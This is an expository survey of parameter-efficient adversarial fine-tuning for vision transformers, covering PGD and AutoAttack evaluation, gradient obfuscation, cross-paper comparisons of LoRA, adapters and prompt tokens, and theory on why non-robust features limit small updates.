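# Parameter-efficient adversarial fine-tuning with adapters, LoRA and visual prompts

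## Adversarial training and the ways to adapt a frozen model

Adversarial training trains a machine learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. An attack algorithm changes each training example to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the changed version. This method normally updates every weight in the network. Parameter-efficient adversarial fine-tuning instead starts from a pretrained network, leaves nearly all of its original weights unchanged, and trains only a small set of parameters, usually less than a tenth of the total. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, to models that link images with text, and to language models.

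### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a test input that stays close to the original by some distance measure but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Most of the experiments on image classifiers use a looser criterion and count any wrong prediction as a success for the attacker. They also usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights.

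An attacker without limits could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, so a definition of robustness needs a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. For images, the budget usually caps the change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value move by at most 8. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them, but a person will rarely notice. Text needs a different budget because words do not change by small amounts.

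Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy more strictly, as the probability that a prediction stays correct under any perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so a published figure comes from a particular attack and is an upper bound on the strict value. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, so many papers also report accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks.

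A model with high clean accuracy can have almost no robust accuracy. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a vision transformer trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. The model has a clean accuracy of 98.65%, but its robust accuracy is 0.00% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

### The min-max objective

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average, so that training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each input. Hua, Gu and colleagues, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, adapt the formula to fine-tuning by splitting the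 parameters into a frozen set $\theta$ and a trained set $\phi$:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta,\phi)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In full adversarial fine-tuning, $\phi$ contains every weight and $\theta$ is empty. In the parameter-efficient case, $\theta$ holds the frozen backbone, and $\phi$ holds the added part and, in most methods, the head (the final layer, which turns features into class scores). Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because the attacker chooses $\delta$ against the whole model and can exploit any weakness in $\theta$, while the defender can change only $\phi$.

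The inner maximum has no closed solution, and the usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original input and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y;\,\theta,\phi))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips any value that has left the budget. Hua and colleagues use seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Starting from the original image, a pixel value that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps, and clipping keeps it there for the last three.

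In each training step with their settings, the program draws a batch of labelled images and runs PGD on them against the complete model, including the added modules. It then feeds the perturbed images through the same model, computes the loss against the correct labels, and uses the gradient of this loss with respect to $\phi$ to update $\phi$ alone. Because each update changes the model slightly, the program has to run a new attack from the start for the next batch. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) attributes the much greater computation of adversarial training, compared with clean training, to this repeated attack. Freezing the backbone does not remove the extra computation, because the gradient still has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach the pixels.

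The inner problem is non-concave, so PGD could stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar loss values. This suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients will usually do about as well with one run as with another. For the outer problem, they rely on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition strictly holds in practice, so the support for the method is mainly empirical.

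They also found that networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. This finding is about the size of the network and doesn't establish how many of its weights have to change, but it gives some reason to doubt that a very small $\phi$ will be enough.

### What the trained set can contain

Most of the methods attach to a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this architecture, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. An extra classification token joins the sequence, and the head predicts the class from that token's final state. Each layer has a self-attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The self-attention block mixes information between tokens using query, key, value and output matrices. The MLP processes each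 token separately with two larger matrices. The base model, ViT-B, has 12 layers, tokens of width 768, and an MLP that widens each token to 3,072 values before narrowing it again.

**Linear probing** trains only the head. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector from the frozen backbone, the class scores are $Vh(x)+b$, and $\phi$ consists of $V$ and $b$. Training cannot change how the backbone computes features, so any feature that an attacker can manipulate by perturbing the input remains vulnerable.

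A **pixel prompt** is a single trained pattern $p$ added to every image, so that the frozen model $f$ computes $f(x+p)$. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, train such prompts for ordinary accuracy on new tasks, using a border 30 pixels wide by default. In the adversarial version, the attacker also adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, so the model receives $x+\delta+p$, and the same $p$ has to help against a different $\delta$ for every image. A related design puts a trainable denoiser $g$ in front of the classifier, which gives $f(g(x))$. Unlike a fixed pattern, the denoiser can adjust its correction to each image.

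**Prompt tokens.** *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang et al., 2022) inserts $k$ trained vectors $P$ between the classification token $c$ and the patch tokens $E$, so the first layer receives $[c, P, E]$ instead of $[c, E]$. Self-attention lets these vectors influence all the other tokens. The shallow version inserts the vectors only before the first layer, and they then pass through the network like any other token. The deep version replaces the outputs at the prompt positions with new trained vectors before each later layer. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) also covers variants in which a small generator network produces the prompt tokens for each image.

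An **adapter** is a small bottleneck inside the network. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), the adapter replaces a token's vector $h$ with $h + U\sigma(Dh)$, leaving out the bias terms. The matrix $D$ shrinks the vector from width $d$ to a much smaller width $m$, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the vector back to $d$. With biases, the adapter has $2md+d+m$ parameters. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each layer, while Hua and colleagues use one, after the MLP.

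**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix $W$ of size $d\times k$ and adds a trained product $BA$ to it, so the layer computes with $W+BA$. $B$ has size $d\times r$ and $A$ has size $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is far below $d$ and $k$. The product can therefore act along at most $r$ independent directions. After training, it can be merged into $W$, so the deployed network has the same shape as the original.

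A **sparse update** trains a small share of the existing weights and adds nothing to the network. A mask $m$ is 1 for the weights being trained and 0 for the rest, and each step applies $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(m\odot\nabla_w L)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) choose the weights that receive the largest gradients during a short trial run of adversarial training.

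LoRA starts with $B$ at zero and an adapter starts with its matrices near zero, so the adapted backbone is initially identical or nearly identical to the pretrained one. It has the same good features, but its robust accuracy is also about zero. All of its robustness must come from training $\phi$.

### Counting the parameters in ViT-B

Yuan and colleagues apply LoRA with rank 32 to the query, key and value matrices and to both MLP matrices. At rank $r$, the low-rank pair for a $d\times k$ matrix has $r(d+k)$ parameters. Each attention matrix is 768 by 768, so its pair has $32\times(768+768)=49{,}152$ parameters, and the three pairs together have 147,456. Each MLP matrix connects 768 values with 3,072, so its pair has $32\times(768+3{,}072)=122{,}880$, and the two pairs together have 245,760. One layer has 393,216 trained parameters and the 12 layers have 4,718,592, about 4.72 million. The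 full network in their experiments has 85.15 million, so the trained share is 5.5%.

The same arithmetic gives the size of the other parts. Only the first row below includes the head. The counts assume ten classes, images of 224 by 224 pixels for the pixel prompt, 50 prompt tokens, and one adapter of width 64 per layer.

| Trained part | Formula | Trained parameters | Share of ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
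| Head only | $Vh(x)+b$ | 7,690 | 0.01% |
| Prompt tokens, first layer | $[c, P, E]$ | 38,400 | under 0.1% |
| Pixel prompt, 30-pixel border | $f(x+p)$ | 69,840 | under 0.1% |
| Prompt tokens, every layer | $[c, P_i, E]$ | 460,800 | 0.5% |
| Adapter | $h+U\sigma(Dh)$ | 1.19 million | 1.4% |
| Sparse update, as in Wang and colleagues | $m\odot\nabla_w L$ | 3.1 million | 3.6% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | $W+BA$ | 4.72 million | 5.5% |

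The methods called "parameter-efficient" thus differ in size by a factor of about 600. Even LoRA varies in size between papers. Hua and colleagues apply it only to the query and value matrices, which at rank 32 would come to 1.18 million parameters, a quarter of the figure for Yuan and colleagues. A result for LoRA in one paper may therefore not carry over to another.

### Why start from a frozen model without robustness

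The simplest way to get a robust classifier for a new task would be to start from an adversarially pretrained model, but few exist. Ngnawé and colleagues note that nearly all widely used pretrained models in public repositories are non-robust, because robust pretraining is expensive and developers prioritize general-purpose features. Someone who wants the strongest available backbone will usually have to take one with standard pretraining and add robustness later.

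Full adversarial fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights for every task. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, take about 35 terabytes of storage, while one shared copy with a hundred LoRA modules takes about 354 gigabytes. Memory use and training time may not fall by the same proportion, because they depend heavily on the attack's computational demands.

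Small updates already work well for ordinary accuracy. Houlsby and colleagues found that adapters came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and Jia and colleagues found that deep prompt tokens beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 image recognition tasks. The pretrained features were presumably close to what these tasks needed, so a small correction was enough. Robustness may require something different, because features from standard pretraining can be very informative about an image and still change sharply under an invisible perturbation.

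Published results disagree on how close small updates can come to full adversarial fine-tuning when the starting model is not robust. Hua and colleagues found that full adversarial fine-tuning was consistently better than every parameter-efficient method from such a start, with linear probing below 5% robust accuracy on both of their datasets. Wang and colleagues, using ViT-B on CIFAR-10, report 41.61% accuracy under AutoAttack for their sparse update and 41.16% for full adversarial fine-tuning.

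Results for full adversarial fine-tuning also vary between papers. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with the same attack and budget, Yuan and colleagues report 48.26%, seven points above the figure from Wang and colleagues, so a small update is best compared with full fine-tuning from the same experiment. Full adversarial fine-tuning can also fail outright on harder tasks, and matching it would then be worth very little. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of a standard vision transformer to tell aircraft models apart, with a budget of only 4/255, the model reached 6.40% clean and 2.80% robust accuracy.

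## How to attack a model that has added modules

An added module changes both the function a classifier computes and the gradient an attacker needs. An attack that follows only the frozen backbone's gradient therefore doesn't measure the robustness of the deployed model. In an experiment with prompt tokens, this mistake raised the measured robust accuracy from about 3% to about 90%.

### Why the gradient must pass through every part

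A denoiser $g$ in front of a classifier $f$ shows the problem most directly. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for the whole system is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^\top\,\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's outputs with respect to its inputs. An attack on the backbone alone leaves out $J_g$ and computes the other factor at $x$ instead of $g(x)$. With a pixel prompt, $J_g$ is the identity matrix, so the attack goes wrong only in where it computes the gradient. Prompt tokens, adapters and LoRA change the computation inside the network, so the gradient differs even at the same image.

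A linear model shows how much it can matter which weights an attack is computed from. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by $w\cdot x$. If each input coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that reduces this lead most is $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, which lowers it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. After fine-tuning changes the weights to $w'$, the same perturbation lowers the lead by only $\varepsilon\sum_i w'_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, where each weight whose sign flipped contributes a negative term. If $w=(1,1)$ and $w'=(1,-1)$, the old perturbation has no effect, so a test that used it would make the model look perfectly robust. A perturbation computed from $w'$ still lowers the lead by $2\varepsilon$, as much as before fine-tuning.

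*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use everything known about the defence, limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and budget).

### Prompt tokens trained against the wrong model

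In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when both training and evaluation ignore the added prompt. They adversarially trained prompt tokens for CIFAR-10 on a ViT-B with standard pretraining, computing the perturbations on the model without its prompt. They then used several attacks on the result, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient, and PGD-10, which takes ten smaller ones.

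| Attack | Model that supplies the gradient | Accuracy, prompts at first layer | Accuracy, prompts at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.21% | 94.84% |
| PGD-10 | Without prompt | 87.62% | 90.3% |
| FGSM | Without prompt | 78.92% | 82.49% |
| PGD-10 | With prompt | 1.15% | 3.04% |

The version with prompts at every layer also trained the patch embedding, the layer that turns image patches into tokens. Neither this nor the larger number of prompts helped much once the attack included the prompt. Switching the training loss to TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions for clean and perturbed images, gave nearly the same result, with 89.65% under the first kind of PGD and 3.17% under the second.

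Eskandar and colleagues also tried two black-box attacks, which do not use the target model's gradients. RayS repeatedly queries the model and needs only the predicted label. It reduced the accuracy of the model with prompts at every layer to 5.06%, while a fully fine-tuned model trained with TRADES kept 56.78%. AdaEA computes perturbations on a group of other models and transfers them to the target. The model with prompts kept 66.55% accuracy against AdaEA, and the TRADES model kept 61.73%. Testing with AdaEA alone would have made the model with prompts seem more robust than the TRADES model. A black-box test is therefore useful here only if the attacker can query the deployed model.

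### The signs of gradient obfuscation

Gradient obfuscation occurs when following the gradient does not reliably raise the loss, so a gradient attack fails even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence rounds pixel values. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network many times in a loop. Of nine defences at a 2018 machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness, seven relied on one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially.

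They also list behaviours that should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no budget at all still leaves some accuracy, although it could replace the whole image.

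The prompt-token experiment shows the first two. Accuracy was 82.49% under FGSM and 90.3% under PGD-10, and RayS reduced it far more than either. Eskandar and colleagues diagnose shattered gradients, but the term fits loosely because the prompted model is smooth and its own gradient works well. Ten steps along that gradient reduced accuracy to 3.04%. The non-adaptive PGD failed because it used another model's gradient, which made it in effect a transfer attack. Extra steps probably fitted the perturbation more closely to that other model, which would explain why one step worked better than ten.

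The same checks can also support a result. Yuan and colleagues attacked their LoRA-based model with ZOO, which uses queries instead of gradients, and with PGD, which uses gradients. The model kept 59.46% accuracy under ZOO, 51.50% under PGD-20 and 51.04% under PGD-100. PGD was stronger than ZOO, and slightly stronger with more steps, as expected when the gradients are sound.

### An ordinary white-box attack under another name

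For prompt tokens, the "adaptive" attack of Eskandar and colleagues is PGD on the deployed model. Their formula maximises the loss of $f(\theta_p, x+\delta)$, where $\theta_p$ is the prompt. This is the inner problem of standard adversarial training, with the prompt counted among the parameters. A white-box attacker knows the prompt by definition. The failure therefore shows the risk of training prompts on attacks against the wrong model, and provides little evidence about prompt tokens themselves. ADAPT, their training method, includes the prompt in every attack.

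Other work on small updates needed no special attack because it used the complete model from the start. Hua and colleagues include both the frozen and the trained parameters in their min-max objective, and Wang and colleagues generate each perturbation against the current model when they select which weights to train.

Some recent defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, explicitly assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not the defence. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a counterattack at test time. Before classifying an image, the user adds a perturbation of up to 4/255 that moves the image's features as far as possible from their original position. Average accuracy on 16 datasets rises from 2.70% to 39.17% under PGD-10 with a budget of 1/255. *FPT-Noise* (2025) makes the same assumption and reports an average gain of 52.41 points. Both results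 may hold against such an attacker, but they are not white-box robust accuracy, so it would be wrong to rank them against figures for adversarial fine-tuning.

The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks hidden as instructions in text a language model reads, notes that many academic evaluations still use non-adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about a deployed defence will probably optimise against it.

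### What AutoAttack adds

Even PGD on the right model can fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

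When the model assigns the correct class $y$ a probability $p_y\approx1$, every other $p_i\approx0$, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found a published model on which a cross-entropy attack left 79.67% accuracy, while an attack with another loss left 41.16%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better.

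AutoAttack is their ensemble of four attacks. The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. The second is Auto-PGD with a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

$$\frac{z_r-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_r$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. The ensemble uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

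Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

The measured robustness of prompt tokens also depends on the attack. In their abstract, Eskandar and colleagues report a robust accuracy of about 40% for ADAPT, which was measured under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, the two versions of ADAPT reach 19.90% and 18.05%.

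### When AutoAttack is not enough

A model with prompt tokens, adapters, LoRA or sparse updates is normally deterministic and differentiable, so AutoAttack suits it well if the attack runs on the complete network. Some other added modules need additional tools.

**Expectation over transformation** deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, a single gradient is only a noisy sample, so the attacker averages several:

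$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded images. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a few fixed patterns, but an attack that averaged over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack for random defences averages 20 gradients at each step.

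**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** deals with steps that have no useful gradient. Rounding pixel values, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real defence $g$ in the forward direction but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If $g(x)\approx x$, the identity function will often do:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

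The forward pass must keep the real $g$. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker or useless. BPDA reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained model that used a discrete encoding of pixel values from 80% to 30%, which was lower than the accuracy of a comparable model without the encoding.

Defences that run an optimisation for each test image are even harder to attack, because their gradients may vanish over many iterations and a simple approximation of them may be too crude. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated nine such defences, including several that purify the input, and found that the reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. For a defence by Qian and colleagues, it fell from 65.07% to 12.6%. Four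 of the nine made an already robust base model weaker, and all nine slowed inference, one by a factor of 518.

One of the four, by Kang and colleagues, shows how a strong attack can fail when it is misused. They added a module to a robust classifier and tested the combination on images that AutoAttack had produced for the classifier alone. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of the test images were clean. Croce and colleagues replaced the clean images with ones that maximised the classifier's loss, whether or not they fooled it. The combination's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the classifier's 53.9% without the module.

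One of the top entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, is a similar case. It uses MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 model appears to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When the attack uses BPDA, accuracy is 73.10%, so the module has made the model slightly less robust.

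No fixed attack procedure works for every design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Why figures from different papers do not compare

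For full adversarial fine-tuning of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack results of Yuan and colleagues differ by seven points from those of Wang and colleagues, and Eskandar and colleagues report a figure lower than both. In the table, PGD has 20 steps for the first two papers and 10 for the third, and the last column gives each paper's own parameter-efficient method.

| Paper | Full fine-tuning, clean | Full fine-tuning, PGD | Full fine-tuning, AutoAttack | Own method, AutoAttack |
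|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 82.83% | 52.85% | 48.26% | 46.97% |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% | 41.61% |
| Eskandar and colleagues | 82.42% | 53.41% | 34.77% | 19.90% |

Under AutoAttack, LoRA scores two to three points below full fine-tuning in both Yuan and colleagues' paper and Wang and colleagues' paper. But the baselines span 13.5 points across papers, so comparing Yuan and colleagues' LoRA result (45.13%) with Wang and colleagues' baseline would wrongly suggest that LoRA is four points better.

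Training settings probably explain part of the spread. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA, while Wang and colleagues report a single initial rate of 0.04. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the main module from FullLoRA, it reached 39.07%, almost eight points below the original result. A rate that suits full fine-tuning may be far too low for a low-rank update, so a comparison within one paper can still disadvantage a competing method.

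The figures from Eskandar and colleagues should be treated with more caution. Their fully fine-tuned model's accuracy is almost 19 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, whereas the other two papers report drops of fewer than five points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack. For prompts trained with another loss, MART, they report 12.1% accuracy under PGD-10 and 15.25% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should normally be the stronger attack. The two evaluations may have used different settings or test images. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their fully fine-tuned TRADES model has 16.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Yuan and colleagues report 67.60% for full fine-tuning with the standard loss.

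All these results are well below the best known for CIFAR-10. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. It is a large convolutional network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. A small update that matches the 48% robust accuracy of full adversarial fine-tuning on ViT-B is about 25 points behind this model.

### A checklist for robustness claims

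- The attacker knows about every added module and test-time step, and the gradient passes through all of them.
- More steps and a larger budget lower the accuracy, and an unlimited budget brings it to about zero.
- An attack that queries the deployed model does no better than the gradient attack.
- The paper reports AutoAttack on the complete model, with expectation over transformation for random parts and BPDA for parts without useful gradients.
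- Full adversarial fine-tuning appears in the same experiment, with the same budget and test images, and each method has its own tuned learning rate.

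## Why features trained without attacks limit what small updates can achieve

A final layer trained on a frozen backbone receives only the features that the backbone computes from an image. If a small perturbation can change those features as much as a change of class would, no new final layer can make the classifier robust. This explains why linear probing on a standard model has almost no robust accuracy. Prompt tokens, adapters and LoRA change the features themselves, so for these methods the argument is only a reason to expect difficulty, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

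### Two images with the same features

Let $\varphi(x)$ be the feature vector the frozen backbone computes for an image $x$. Suppose an attacker can perturb an image $u$ of class A and an image $v$ of class B within the budget so that $\varphi(u+\delta)=\varphi(v+\delta')$. Any head, however large, then receives the same input for both perturbed images and gives the same output, so it misclassifies at least one of them. If the head outputs probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to the two correct classes sum to at most 1.

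Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, turn this argument into a measurement. For each pair of images from different classes, they look for the smallest budget that allows a collision:

$$\varepsilon^*(u,v)=\min\big\{\max(\|\delta\|,\|\delta'\|)\;:\;\varphi(u+\delta)=\varphi(v+\delta')\big\}$$

If the head received the whole image, the collision requiring the smallest budget would be at the midpoint between $u$ and $v$, and that budget would be half the distance between them. A backbone that discards information can lower this budget but never raise it. With a linear backbone $\varphi(x)=Lx$, for example, the attacker has to cancel only the part of $v-u$ that $L$ preserves.

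Bhagoji and colleagues use the list of colliding pairs to compute the lowest average loss that any head could reach. They tested small networks on two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation. Standard training produced less robust features than adversarial training. Narrow layers and ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) made collisions easier. The method does not handle attention, so it cannot compute this minimum loss for a vision transformer.

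### The margin a linear head needs

A linear head can fail even without an exact collision. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, it predicts the sign of $w\cdot\varphi(x)+b$. The prediction stays correct under every allowed attack exactly when

$$y\,(w\cdot\varphi(x)+b)\;>\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,y\,w\cdot\big(\varphi(x)-\varphi(x+\delta)\big)$$

The left side is the margin on the clean image, and the right side is the most an attack can reduce it. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten raises both sides tenfold, so scaling up the weights does not help. The head needs a direction in feature space along which the classes lie far apart and the attack moves the features only a little, and whether one exists depends on the backbone.

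Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a version for several classes. If $z_j$ is the score for class $j$ and $W_j$ the corresponding row of the head's weights, the prediction is robust whenever

$$\max_{\delta}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

The condition is sufficient for robustness because an attack changes the lead of class $y$ over class $j$ by $(W_y-W_j)\cdot(\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x))$, and the size of this dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The condition is not necessary, because an attack may push the features in directions that the head ignores. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a robust backbone, 42.2% of images were robust to the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition.

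### A worked example

Suppose that a backbone computes just two features for a problem with two equally common classes.

- The stable feature $s$ equals $y$ on 70% of the images in each class and $-y$ on the other 30%. An attack can change it by at most 0.2.
- The fragile feature $t$ equals $2y$ on every image, but an attack can change it by up to 3.

A head that predicts the sign of $s+t$ has perfect clean accuracy, with a margin of 3 on most images and 1 on the rest. An attack can lower the margin by 3.2, so robust accuracy is 0%. A head that uses only $s$ has a margin of 1 on 70% of the images. An attack can lower that margin by at most 0.2, so clean and robust accuracy are both 70%.

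No head of any kind can exceed 70% accuracy here under attack. The images with $s=1$ include 70% of the class $+1$ images, with $t=2$, and 30% of the class $-1$ images, with $t=-2$. An attacker can move $t$ to 0 in both groups, which makes their features identical. The head must then misclassify one group, and accuracy is highest when that is the smaller one. The same holds for the images with $s=-1$. Adversarial training of the head can therefore find the stable feature, but it lowers clean accuracy by 30 points and cannot make $t$ usable.

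An update inside the backbone could do better. If it reduced the largest change in $t$ from 3 to 1.5, a head that used only $t$ would have a margin of 2 on every image, and robust accuracy would rise to 100%.

### Where fragile features come from

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets contain many features like $t$. They call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst allowed perturbation:

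$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. In the example, the attack lowers the average for $s$ from 0.4 to 0.2 and the average for $t$ from 2 to −1. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so nothing in it favors $s$ over $t$.

To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. When the target classes were chosen at random, a new model trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It classified 43.7% correctly when each original class always received the same wrong label, even though a model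 that learned from the visible content would then give wrong answers.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image for each training image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained model computed nearly the same features for both. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy. When they used a standard model to make the images, the resulting classifier had almost no robust accuracy. These results do not show that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a way to construct some that do not.

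Features can be fragile because each one is only weakly related to the label. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* uses a model in which many features each equal $\eta y$, where $y$ is the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $n$ of them gives 99% accuracy once $\eta\ge 2.33/\sqrt{n}$, so with 10,000 features, $\eta$ can be as small as 0.0233. An attacker who shifts every feature by twice that amount against the label reverses the average and reduces accuracy to 1%.

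Fine-tuning on clean images seems to increase a model's reliance on such features. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ViT-B with seven methods and measured its robustness throughout, using attacks with a budget of only 1/255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of object photographs in 256 classes, robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. Training fewer weights did not in itself prevent this pattern, though it gave a somewhat better balance between clean and robust accuracy on some datasets.

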